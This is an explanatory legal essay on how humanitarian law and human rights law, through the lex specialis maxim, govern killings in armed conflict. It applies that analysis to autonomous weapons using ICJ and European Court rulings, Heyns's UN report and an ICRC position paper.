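# Humanitarian Law, Human Rights Law and Autonomous Weapons: The Lex Specialis Question

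## When do humanitarian law and human rights law allow a person to be killed?

Two bodies of international law regulate when a state may kill. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight and whom they may attack. International human rights law (IHRL) governs what states owe to individuals at all times, including respect for the right to life. Humanitarian law assumes that armies will use force to defeat each other, and it limits the harm they may do. Human rights law began as a way to protect individuals from abuse by their own state.

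The difference between the two bodies of law can decide whether a killing is lawful. Suppose software on a state's armed drone picks out a commander of an armed group in a rural district and fires on him while he is walking home alone. If the state and the group are in an armed conflict, humanitarian law will ordinarily permit the strike. If there is no armed conflict, only human rights law applies, and the strike is almost certainly unlawful because the man was not threatening anyone at that moment.

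Such a drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) uses nearly the same one. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, meant much the same thing in 2013 by "lethal autonomous robotics". The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a pre-programmed target profile, so the people who launch it may not know exactly whom it will hit, or where and when.

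### The human rights standard

The central text is Article 6 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which states that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Article 4 allows derogation, meaning that a state may formally suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it does not allow a state to suspend Article 6, even in war. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, allows derogation from the right to life for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. As of 2013, no European state had ever used this provision, according to *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Geneva.

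Whether a killing violates the Covenant therefore depends largely on the word "arbitrarily", which the Covenant does not define. The fullest official interpretation is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. Under this interpretation, a killing that breaks domestic or international law is generally arbitrary. A killing that domestic law authorises can also be arbitrary if it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate. The Committee accepts that a public emergency may affect whether a particular killing was arbitrary, so the ban on derogation keeps the rule in force during a war but does not settle what the rule then requires. General comments do not bind states in the way the treaty does.

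The standard for ordinary policing, known as the law enforcement standard, is much clearer. Lethal force is a last resort against a threat to life that the particular person poses. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which are also non-binding, officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related situations, such as arresting someone who presents that kind of danger and resists. Before firing, they must identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to heed it, unless the warning would put someone at risk or would plainly be pointless. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The Human Rights Committee states explicitly that officers may not use potentially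 lethal force to stop a suspect who runs from custody and endangers nobody, even if he may get away as a result.

States also have duties before and after a shooting. Commanders must plan operations to reduce the chance that anyone will need to fire. In a 2005 case that Gaggioli describes, Turkish security forces killed armed members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in a raid that had turned into a gunfight. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of the right to life, partly because the forces lacked non-lethal weapons and training in non-lethal methods of arrest. After an operation, the state must investigate any potentially unlawful killing, and the Human Rights Committee expects the investigation to be independent, prompt and normally criminal. The investigation should establish, among other things, why the authorities targeted that person.

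The Committee applied this standard as early as 1982, in a case from Colombia. Police lay in wait for suspected guerrillas at a house in Bogotá and shot them, although the suspects were unarmed. As Gaggioli summarises the decision, the police gave no warning or chance to surrender and had no legitimate aim such as self-defence or arrest. Suspected membership of an armed group did not justify the killings.

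### When humanitarian law begins to apply

A state can rely on the more permissive rules of humanitarian law only in an armed conflict. Whether one exists is a question of fact. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) explains that an armed conflict can exist without a declaration of war or recognition by the parties, regardless of which side had good reason to fight.

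Any resort to armed force by one state against another is enough to create an armed conflict, however short the clash or few the casualties, with some marginal exceptions. For example, if a coast guard tries to board another state's vessel on suspicion of illegal fishing and the crew resists, the ICRC does not necessarily count that as an armed conflict.

The threshold is higher for fighting between a state and a non-state group. The group must be sufficiently organised, and the violence must be sufficiently intense. The same tests apply to fighting between two such groups. Riots and occasional exchanges of fire between a criminal gang and the police ordinarily do not meet them. In those situations, the law enforcement standard governs the state's use of force, however frightening the violence is.

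Both tests are matters of degree, and international law has no central authority that classifies a situation while it is going on, so the parties have to do it themselves. A government may deny that there is a conflict because it does not want to give the rebels legitimacy. Turkey, as Gaggioli notes, did not recognise an armed conflict with the PKK on its territory. A government that wants wider permission to kill has an incentive to say that there is one. Even during a war, humanitarian law governs a particular use of force only if that force is connected to the conflict. Police who confront an ordinary bank robber during a civil war are still doing police work. So are soldiers who confront him, since most of the experts at the ICRC meeting thought that being a soldier or a police officer does not by itself determine which rules apply.

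### The humanitarian law standard

The first rule in an armed conflict is distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Whether a person may be attacked therefore depends on their status or conduct. A party may attack members of the enemy's armed forces because of their status, except for medical and religious personnel. It may also attack the fighters of an organised armed group, whom Gaggioli defines as members whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat a person as a civilian.

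Humanitarian law presumes that attacking a legitimate target is militarily necessary, so the attacker does not have to show that the target was about to hurt anyone. The attack may come at any time, without warning the target, unless the person is *hors de combat* (in the enemy's hands, surrendering, or incapacitated by wounds or sickness). To protect people nearby, the rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The attacker must also warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, if circumstances permit.

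Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must ever capture instead of kill. Gaggioli reports the ICRC's view that a party may kill a legitimate target at any time unless it is clear that its forces could capture or otherwise disable the person at no additional risk to themselves. This view was highly controversial among the experts the ICRC consulted. Even under this view, a soldier may shoot a legitimate target by default and loses that permission only where killing is manifestly unnecessary, whereas a police officer has a default duty to arrest and needs a reason to shoot.

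Humanitarian law may grant less than a right to kill. Gaggioli writes that parties are permitted to attack enemy personnel, "or at least are not legally barred from" doing so. If humanitarian law merely does not prohibit these attacks, there is more room for another body of law to prohibit them.

### Two meanings of proportionality

Both standards contain a requirement of proportionality, and the shared word causes a good deal of confusion.

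Under humanitarian law, an attacker must weigh civilian harm against military gain. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The life of the legitimate target does not count as harm in this comparison. If a commander is alone in a farmhouse that is itself a military objective, and nothing civilian is nearby, the attack passes this test because there is no civilian harm to weigh.

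Under human rights law, the target's life is the first consideration in judging whether force is proportionate. The test compares the danger he poses with the harm that force would do to him and to bystanders. If the commander poses no imminent threat of death or serious injury, lethal force against him is disproportionate even if nothing else would stop him. If he does pose such a threat, the officers may use only as much force as the threat requires.

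Suppose the commander's two children are in the house. Humanitarian law prohibits the attack if their probable deaths would be excessive compared with the military value of killing him, but they might not be excessive if he is important enough. Human rights law is stricter because it requires the state to avoid harm to bystanders as far as possible. Even so, a bystander's death does not automatically violate the right to life, and the case law that Gaggioli cites leaves room for such deaths where the force was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate.

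A statement that a weapon can or cannot "comply with proportionality" therefore means little unless it is clear which test the speaker means. The humanitarian law test requires an estimate of civilian losses and military value, while the human rights law test requires a judgement about what a particular person is about to do.

### Two sleeping men

The contrast exists whether or not machines are involved. In a war between two states, the enemy may bomb a barracks where a conscript is asleep, subject to the rules that protect civilians. He is unarmed and will threaten nobody before morning, but being asleep does not make him *hors de combat*.

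In another case, a man suspected of three murders is asleep in his flat in a country at peace, and the police know the address. They may surround the building, go in and arrest him, and they may shoot if he reaches for a gun and there is no safer way to stop him. They may not shoot him in his bed, even if they are convinced that he will kill again next month. He may well be a far worse man than the conscript, but neither standard depends on how bad a person is.

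The hard case lies in between, and the ICRC put a version of it to the 22 practitioners and academics at its 2012 meeting. During a civil war, a fighter from an armed group is asleep at home with his family, in an area the government controls. He is a legitimate target, like the conscript, but he could also be arrested, like the suspect. Gaggioli reports that the experts were divided.

### The lex specialis maxim

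Human rights law does not stop when a war starts, so both it and humanitarian law can cover the same killing in an armed conflict. For years the usual view was that human rights law applied in peacetime and humanitarian law in war. The United Nations' *International Legal Protection of Human Rights in Armed Conflict* (2011) calls that distinction inaccurate and treats the two bodies of law as complementary in armed conflict. A few experts at the ICRC meeting still rejected the application of human rights law in war, but the great majority accepted it.

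The traditional tool for overlaps of this kind is the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, which means that the special rule prevails over the general one. The reasoning is that whoever made the more specific rule had considered the situation more closely. In 1996, the International Court of Justice brought the maxim into the law on killing in war.

Lawyers use the maxim either to displace a general rule with a special one or to interpret the general rule in light of the special one. Suppose a traffic code requires every driver to stop at a red light, but another provision lets an ambulance on an emergency call drive through. The two provisions conflict, so the special one displaces the general one for the ambulance. If the general rule instead only forbids careless driving, the provisions do not conflict. The ambulance provision helps a judge decide what counts as careless on an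 emergency call, and the general rule still applies to everything else the driver does. The word "arbitrarily" in Article 6 is open-ended in the same way as "careless".

If humanitarian law displaces the right to life altogether, the human rights duties attached to that right, such as the duty to investigate a suspicious death, may no longer apply. Those duties can still apply alongside humanitarian law if it only helps determine what "arbitrarily" means.

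The maxim also provides no test for deciding which rule is the special one. Humanitarian law seems the obvious candidate because states made it for war, but according to the ICRC report, some scholars think its rules on attack are too unclear to prevail in conflicts with armed groups. In their view, the law enforcement standard prevails instead. Others would decide based on the circumstances, such as how much control the state had over the area and how intense the violence there was.

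## Which law governs a killing when both apply?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, first applied the lex specialis maxim to killing in war in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked the court in 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that any use would violate the right to life in Article 6 of the Covenant. The judges addressed that argument in two short paragraphs, which lawyers have been interpreting ever since.

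### The 1996 opinion

According to paragraph 24, other states replied that the Covenant mentions neither war nor weapons, and that nobody had ever expected it to regulate nuclear arms. They suggested that the Covenant protects people in peacetime, while the law of armed conflict governs unlawful deaths in hostilities.

In paragraph 25 the Court rejected this reply but gave those states most of what they wanted. It reasoned as follows:

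1. The Covenant continues to protect people in war, except where a state derogates under Article 4.
2. Article 4 does not allow derogation from the right to life.
3. The right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life therefore "applies also in hostilities".
4. The test of what is arbitrary, however, comes from the applicable lex specialis, meaning the law that regulates the conduct of hostilities.
5. Whether a death from a certain weapon in war violates Article 6 thus "can only be decided by reference to the law applicable in armed conflict". Nobody can deduce the answer from the Covenant's own terms.

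The right to life stays in force during armed conflict, but it doesn't provide its own test for whether a killing in combat is lawful. The ICJ listed the law most directly relevant to nuclear weapons as the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, the law of armed conflict and any specific treaties on nuclear weapons, but did not include the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The argument that autonomous weapons violate the right to life has the same form as the one some states made about nuclear weapons. In armed conflict, proponents of either argument must first show a breach of humanitarian law.

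Advisory opinions do not bind states, although governments and other courts treat this one as authoritative. The Court also wrote only about the conduct of hostilities, and some killings in a war are not part of it. Paragraph 25 gives little help, for example, in judging a guard who shoots a detainee during a disturbance in a prison camp.

### Later rulings of the Court

The ICJ returned to the subject in *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Israel denied that the Covenant applied there, arguing that humanitarian law protects people in a conflict, whereas human rights treaties protect citizens from their own government in peacetime.

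In paragraph 105 the Court recalled that it had rejected a similar argument in 1996. In paragraph 106 it extended the principle from the Covenant to human rights conventions in general, and said that a right may belong to humanitarian law alone, to human rights law alone, or to both. The Court said that to answer the General Assembly's question it would consider both human rights law and, "as lex specialis", humanitarian law.

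The Court did not assign any right to any of the three groups. The detailed entitlements of prisoners of war look like a matter for humanitarian law alone, and the right to marry looks like a matter for human rights law alone. The right to life must be a matter for both, given what the Court held in 1996. But a judge who knows that both bodies of law are relevant still does not know what to do when they conflict.

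The ICJ had also come to use the term *lex specialis* more broadly. In 1996 it used the term to explain where to find the test for one word in one article, but in 2004 it applied the term to humanitarian law as a whole. A government could therefore cite the 2004 opinion as support for a general rule that humanitarian law takes priority. The ICJ did not need such a rule to decide the case, however, because it found that the barrier breached both humanitarian law and human rights treaties.

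A year later, the ICJ (2005) decided *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Uganda. As a judgment, it bound both states. In the passage on applicable law, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, the court quoted the three situations from the Wall opinion. It then summarised that opinion as concluding that both branches of law "would have to be taken into consideration", but left out the words "as lex specialis".

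The omission is only weak evidence that the ICJ was retreating from the maxim. The judges quoted their earlier opinion with approval, and they had no reason on these facts to rank the two bodies of law. Ugandan troops had killed and tortured civilians and had failed to distinguish civilian from military targets. In Kisangani, six days of indiscriminate shelling between Ugandan and Rwandan forces had killed more than 760 civilians. The ICJ listed the breaches of Article 6 of the Covenant together with those of the humanitarian rules on distinction and precautions, and did not separately explain what made the deaths arbitrary. Its approach is equally consistent with the 1996 method, under which an unlawful attack is also an arbitrary killing, and with applying each body of law independently.

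In July 2024 the Court gave another advisory opinion, on Israel's policies and practices in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, and reaffirmed that human rights conventions continue to apply in armed conflict and under occupation. It found that Israel had systematically failed to prevent or punish settlers' attacks on Palestinians and had itself used excessive force against Palestinians. This breached its duties under both humanitarian law and human rights law, including Article 6, so the two again led to the same result. The Court has not yet decided a case in which humanitarian law clearly permitted a killing and a human rights treaty arguably did not.

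### Displacement, interpretation or conflict

There are three ways to understand these rulings. Take again the drone that fires on a commander while he walks home alone, and suppose the state is in an armed conflict with his group. He is a legitimate target, no civilians are nearby, and he is not threatening anyone.

If humanitarian law displaces human rights law, the strike raises no question under the Covenant. Israel's argument in the Wall proceedings comes closest to this view. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Committee, Israel acknowledged that the two bodies of law may converge in some respects but maintained that they remain distinct and apply in different circumstances.

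The United States takes a milder position. In 2011 it told the Committee that it did not claim the Covenant ceases to apply in wartime. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, last updated in 2023, resolves apparent conflicts by treating the law of war as the lex specialis and the controlling law on the conduct of hostilities.

Complete displacement contradicts the Court's statement that the right to life applies in hostilities. The American rule of priority is easier to reconcile with paragraph 25, since under both, humanitarian law determines whether an attack is lawful. The rule leaves uncertain whether other duties that come with the right to life, such as the duty to investigate, still apply alongside the rules on targeting.

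**Interpretation.** If humanitarian law supplies the meaning of "arbitrarily", the Covenant applies to the strike and the state has complied with it. This is the most natural reading of the 1996 opinion.

The Human Rights Committee adopted a version of it in paragraph 64 of General Comment No. 36. Article 6 continues to apply to the conduct of hostilities, and the Committee regards the two bodies of law as complementary. Lethal force that complies with humanitarian law and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary". Attacks that break humanitarian law and endanger civilians also violate Article 6. The Committee expects states to investigate suspected violations. It also expects them, in general, to disclose their criteria for attacking people and whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

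The ICJ had held that whether a death in hostilities was arbitrary could be decided "only" under the law of armed conflict. By writing "in general" in paragraph 64, the Committee leaves room for a killing that complies with humanitarian law but is still arbitrary, though the paragraph gives no example.

William Schabas, a scholar of international criminal law and human rights, doubts that either approach can work. In *Lex Specialis? Belt and Suspenders?* (2007), he argues that both the ICJ's maxim and the Committee's complementary approach overlook a basic difference between the two bodies of law. Humanitarian law applies equally to both sides no matter who started the war, so the aggressor's soldiers have the same permission to kill as the defender's. In his view, human rights law must take into account who started the war, because an unlawful war is itself an assault on the right to life.

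The objection is serious for the interpretive reading. Humanitarian law does not prohibit a soldier in an invading army from shooting an enemy soldier in battle. Yet in another paragraph of the same general comment, the Committee states that aggression resulting in deaths automatically violates Article 6. On that view, the invading state violates the right to life even when its soldier kills within the rules of war, so humanitarian law cannot be the only test of whether a killing is arbitrary.

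If both bodies of law apply in full, humanitarian law permits the strike on the commander and the law enforcement standard forbids it. Lawyers call this a norm conflict, meaning that interpretation alone cannot reconcile the two rules. The Wall opinion allows for such a conflict, since under it both bodies of law can govern the same right. Paragraph 25 of the 1996 opinion rules it out for Article 6 in hostilities, because the Covenant has no separate test there that could conflict with humanitarian law.

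Whether the two bodies of law truly conflict also depends on what kind of permission humanitarian law gives. If it only refrains from prohibiting the strike, the state can obey both by holding its fire, and the stricter rule governs. If it gives the state a right to attack, the stricter rule takes that right away. The argument for the stricter rule is weaker in practice than in theory, because applying the rule consistently would make much ordinary fighting between armies a human rights violation, including attacks on troops who are resting or retreating. Few governments would accept a treaty on those terms.

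### The European Court's problem

Judges can avoid the conflict under the Covenant by relying on the word "arbitrarily", which does not appear in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Apart from the death penalty, Article 2 permits deaths only when they result from force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent a detainee's escape, or to lawfully quell a riot or insurrection. Bombing a barracks where enemy conscripts are asleep does not obviously serve any of these purposes.

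The European Court of Human Rights had already faced a similar difficulty over detention in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). British forces had captured an Iraqi man during the 2003 invasion and held him for some days in a camp. Article 5 of the Convention lists the only permitted grounds for detention, which do not include holding prisoners of war, and the United Kingdom had not derogated from it. The majority nevertheless read Article 5 in light of the Geneva Conventions, which permit such detention in a war between states, and found no violation. Four judges dissented on this point because they thought the Court could not add a ground that the text excluded.

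By the same reasoning, the European Court of Human Rights could in principle add an exception to Article 2 for lawful killing in war. It seemed to have an opportunity to do so in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, its July 2025 judgment on Russia's conduct in Ukraine, including the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014.

In paragraphs 425 to 431, the judges noted that the ICJ had not invoked lex specialis in its 2005 judgment, and that they had never used the term to describe the relationship either. They use humanitarian law to interpret the scope of Convention rights, but there is "no circumstance" in which it excludes those rights completely. Humanitarian law therefore cannot displace those rights for states bound by the Convention. The judges also accepted that, without a derogation, interpretation may fail to resolve a conflict between some provisions of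 the two bodies of law.

In paragraphs 450 to 466, the judges then considered whether the downing of MH17 raised such a conflict. It would do so only if humanitarian law had permitted the attack, so they examined that first. Someone in territory under Russian control had fired a missile at the airliner from a Buk launcher supplied by Russia, killing all 298 civilians on board. The launcher's crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

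The launcher's own radar could positively identify only friendly military aircraft. It classed everything else, military or civilian, as a "foe". A full Buk system includes a separate target acquisition radar and a command post, but this launcher was operating alone. Russia gave the Court no evidence that anyone had taken other steps to verify the target, and the judges inferred that nobody had.

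The European Court of Human Rights therefore found a breach of the rules on distinction and precautions. Because the attack was unlawful under humanitarian law, there was no conflict with human rights law to resolve, and the attack also served none of the purposes in Article 2. The judges did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction, because nobody had shown that this mistake was reasonable. The finding rests on the limits of the launcher's identification system and the lack of any other check, and a court could assess an autonomous weapon on the same grounds.

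The judges also based some of their findings in the case on human rights law itself. They found that Russia had failed to protect the passengers before the attack, which it could have done by, for instance, warning airlines or telling Ukraine that the launcher was there. They found that Russia committed a further violation by failing to investigate, and noted that the Convention's duty to investigate is broader than the one in humanitarian law.

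In *Hassan*, the Court said it would interpret Article 5 in light of humanitarian law only where the state specifically asked it to. Russia did not take part in the merits stage of the MH17 case and made no such request. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's case law, suggested that the MH17 judgment may mark a shift towards a more active use of humanitarian law. *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore* (Nakashidze, 2025) offers a narrower explanation, that the requirement may apply only when the two bodies of law conflict. This makes sense, since a state that relies on humanitarian law in such a conflict is seeking a permission that the Convention does not give it. In the MH17 case, humanitarian law only confirmed that the killing was unlawful.

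### Killings that humanitarian law permits

The hardest question, how to treat killings that comply with humanitarian law when the state has not derogated, came up again with Russia's wider campaign of shelling and bombing. In paragraph 747, the judges considered only attacks that did not comply with humanitarian law, because those were the attacks Ukraine had complained about. They said the question did "not therefore arise for consideration". Nakashidze points out that Russia's absence made the question easier to avoid, because nobody was there to argue that particular attacks had been lawful.

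Two organisations that intervened in the case had proposed answers. The Geneva Academy, a research institute, argued that the Court should presume that an attack that respects humanitarian law is lawful under Article 2, particularly in a war between states. It would keep the law enforcement standard for other situations within a war, such as the use of force against detainees or people whose status is in doubt. It also thought that human rights law could sometimes require more than humanitarian law, for example when a siege starves civilians along with the soldiers it is meant to defeat.

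The Human Rights Law Centre reached a similar result but acknowledged more openly that fitting humanitarian law into Article 2 would mean "a significant departure" from the text. The drafters had instead provided a derogation for lawful acts of war in Article 15, but no state has ever used it. The Centre suggested that, in line with this practice, the Court could read the exception into Article 2, as it had read one into Article 5 in *Hassan*. Article 2 would then work much like Article 6 of the Covenant.

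The objection is that a permission written expressly for derogating states would become available to all states, and Article 15 would lose much of its purpose. The judges' repeated references to the absence of a derogation suggest that they take the objection seriously. Nakashidze reads these references as a sign that the Court would be ready to apply humanitarian law directly if a state did derogate.

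For now, a state bound by the Convention cannot be sure how the Court would judge the strike on the commander, even if the strike complied with humanitarian law. The Court would first have to find that he was within the state's jurisdiction, which is a separate dispute for strikes abroad. If he was, and the state had not derogated, the Court would have to either add an exception to Article 2 or hold that a lawful act of war had violated the right to life.

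## Does the right to life limit autonomous weapons in armed conflict?

On the International Court of Justice's 1996 reading, a death in hostilities violates the Covenant only if the attack broke humanitarian law. This makes it hard to use the right to life against autonomous weapons in general. The main attempt to do so was Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Heyns asked every state to suspend at least the testing, production, transfer and use of these weapons until governments agreed on an international framework (paragraph 113), and left open whether a permanent ban should follow. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, and their recommendations do not bind states.

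The report's structure fits the doctrine of *lex specialis*, though it never uses the phrase. For armed conflict, Heyns asks mainly whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, while for uses elsewhere he applies the stricter standards of human rights law. Four years later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns stated explicitly that humanitarian law determines whether a killing in hostilities is arbitrary. His objections to the weapons in wartime have to be compatible with that premise, and some fit it much better than others.

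### Distinction and proportionality

In paragraphs 63 to 74, Heyns doubts that machines can reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Their sensors may be inadequate, and programmers would have to turn phrases such as "direct participation in hostilities" into code. A machine might not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. In a guerrilla war, it might have to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Proportionality may be harder still, because lawyers explain it through ideas such as good faith and the "reasonable military commander", and the military value of a target keeps changing.

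The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already proposed a technical answer, an "ethical governor" that would make a military robot follow these rules. Heyns takes the idea seriously. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. He concludes that some uses could comply, such as deploying a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield (paragraph 74), especially if it works alongside human soldiers (paragraph 109).

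This objection is compatible with the 1996 rule. If a commander uses a machine that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, the attack is unlawful under humanitarian law, and the resulting deaths are arbitrary under Article 6. The right to life adds no further test for the attack itself, but it can add a duty to investigate. If the people killed were within the state's jurisdiction, their families may also be able to complain to a human rights body.

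The objection also weakens as the machines improve. Yuval Shany, who sat on the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment No. 36, expects that machines will eventually make more accurate targeting decisions than soldiers do (*To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, 2024). He argues that the proper comparison is with real soldiers, who get tired and make mistakes, and not with ideal ones.

Arkin defends autonomous weapons on the ground that they might save lives overall. But as Heyns points out, under humanitarian law each attack must be judged separately. A lower error rate across a whole war is a good argument against a ban, but a commander cannot use it to excuse an indiscriminate attack on one town.

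Heyns also argues that total deaths could rise even if fewer people die in each war, because states that risk none of their own soldiers may fight more wars. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he cites, object that the same reasoning would condemn drones and smart bombs. Heyns answers that reducing the risk to one side differs from removing it altogether. His worry is reasonable, but it concerns how often states go to war, while the 1996 test for an arbitrary killing applies to the attack that caused a particular death.

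### The ICRC's argument from humanitarian law

A March 2026 position paper from the ICRC reaches a stricter conclusion about these rules than Heyns does. It does not cover human rights law, ethics, accountability or the Martens Clause.

It argues mainly that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before they activate it. They must therefore make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

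Users can do this more easily for a warship or a military radar, which will probably still be a military objective an hour later, than for a person, whose status can change in seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but not if he is taking them to help the enemy. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that large-scale use of machines that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

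If the ICRC is right, humanitarian law already prohibits many of the uses that worried Heyns, and so the right to life does too. But the ICRC does not claim that existing law bans every autonomous weapon aimed at people, and it recommends a new treaty to do so. Shany notes that the ICRC relied mainly on ethics when it first proposed this ban in 2021. The 2026 paper gives the proposal a basis in the rules on attack, although a machine that could reliably recognise surrender and injury would weaken that basis.

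### Must a human decide to kill?

In paragraph 90, Heyns reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro that would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. It has three steps:

1. Humanitarian law implicitly requires a human being to decide to use lethal force.
2. Nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process. As Heyns explains in 2017, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, and they cannot hand over an authority they do not have.
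3. A killing on which a machine decides is therefore inherently arbitrary and violates the right to life.

The conclusion about Article 6 depends entirely on the first step, which is a claim about humanitarian law. Under the 1996 rule, the word "arbitrarily" alone cannot support that claim. In paragraph 89, Heyns suggests two sources for it in humanitarian law.

One is the Hague Convention of 1907, which he quotes as requiring any combatant "to be commanded by a person". The full phrase, in Article 1 of the regulations annexed to the convention, is "a person responsible for his subordinates". Militias and volunteer corps must meet this condition to have the rights and duties of belligerents, along with others such as carrying arms openly and wearing a recognisable emblem. The provision does not regulate how a weapon selects its target. It could apply to a machine only if the machine were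 a combatant, and the ICRC treats autonomous weapons as weapons. Even if the machine were a combatant, a human officer could command it.

The Martens Clause is more promising. It protects combatants as well as civilians, as Asaro's argument requires, by keeping them under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where treaties are silent. But it is very general. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, yet it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause did not settle whether nuclear weapons are lawful, it is hard to derive from it a precise rule that a human must choose each target. Heyns appeals to the strong reactions that "killer robots" provoke, which may be evidence of public conscience, but he does not show that states accept such a rule as law.

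Existing law better supports a more modest version of Asaro's first step. The ICRC points out that some duties of precaution are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and infers that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful. But someone can make that judgement when activating the weapon, without knowing which person it will strike.

Heyns does not require a human decision every time a weapon fires. He imagines a military commander in a building with several civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful if the commander is important enough. A machine that went in and killed only him would spare the civilians, and Heyns thinks using it could be acceptable if a human had identified the target and the machine struck soon after launch. On this version, Asaro's argument excludes only weapons whose users decide too little, and the dispute becomes how much they must decide.

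Heyns also compares these weapons to a mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies reject because it prevents a judge from considering the particular case. The comparison depends on enemy soldiers being entitled to individual consideration before an attack. Humanitarian law permits attacks on soldiers because of their status, so the comparison supports limiting these weapons only if human rights law determines whether an attack is lawful.

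### Responsibility and the duty to investigate

A robot cannot bear responsibility for an unlawful killing, so Heyns asks in paragraphs 75 to 81 who could. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, and a commander may not understand the weapon's software well enough to meet this test. It is also doubtful that programmers or manufacturers could be held responsible, because so many people contribute to one machine and victims would have to sue in a foreign country. Heyns argues that if nobody can suitably be held responsible, using the weapon should count as unlawful.

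The 1996 opinion does not resolve this objection, because the ICJ did not discuss the other duties that come with the right to life. The duty to investigate suspected violations continues in armed conflict, but the Human Rights Committee does not expect an inquiry into every death. In its view, states' broader duty to investigate whenever their authorities appear to have used lethal force applies "outside the immediate context of an armed conflict" (paragraph 29).

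The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, took a similar view in its General Comment No. 3 of 2015. Kebebew's *Africa, The AfCHPR on the interplay between human rights and IHL* reproduces the main passages for the ICRC's casebook. Under paragraph 15, a state that fails to investigate killings by its agents violates the right to life by that failure alone. In paragraph 20, the Commission acknowledges the practical difficulties of war but requires "all feasible measures of accountability" and does not accept state secrecy as an excuse.

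After a suspicious strike by an autonomous weapon, investigators would need to find out why the weapon fired at that person. If it keeps no usable record, the state may be unable to investigate properly, and so may violate the right to life even if the strike was lawful. This is a strong argument for two of the conditions Heyns proposes in paragraph 81, that states should assign responsibility before they use the weapon, and that they should record its operation and review every lethal use.

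The duty to investigate deaths under the right to life is a weaker argument for a ban, because a proper investigation may find that no individual was at fault, and the state can still be responsible for what its weapon did. If humanitarian law displaces human rights law, only humanitarian law's own duty remains, which is mainly to investigate and prosecute serious violations.

### Dignity

In 2013 Heyns asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they comply with humanitarian law. By 2017 he had developed this into an argument about the right to dignity. Heyns argues that a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. In his view, an autonomous weapon violates that right because it treats the soldier as an object to destroy and gives him no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

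Heyns admits that most people under attack in a modern war have no such chance anyway, but he thinks the possibility matters. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Stigler could lawfully have shot it down, but he escorted it to safety. Unlike a machine set to use all the force the law allows, a human soldier can refrain from a lawful killing.

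Heyns's argument from dignity seems to avoid the problem that defeats Asaro's, because the 1996 rule explains the word "arbitrarily" in the right to life and does not mention a right to dignity. However, the Covenant contains no general right to dignity. As Heyns acknowledges, it refers to dignity only in passing, in the article on detainees, and the European Convention does not recognise dignity as a right. The African Charter does, so his argument has its clearest treaty basis in Africa.

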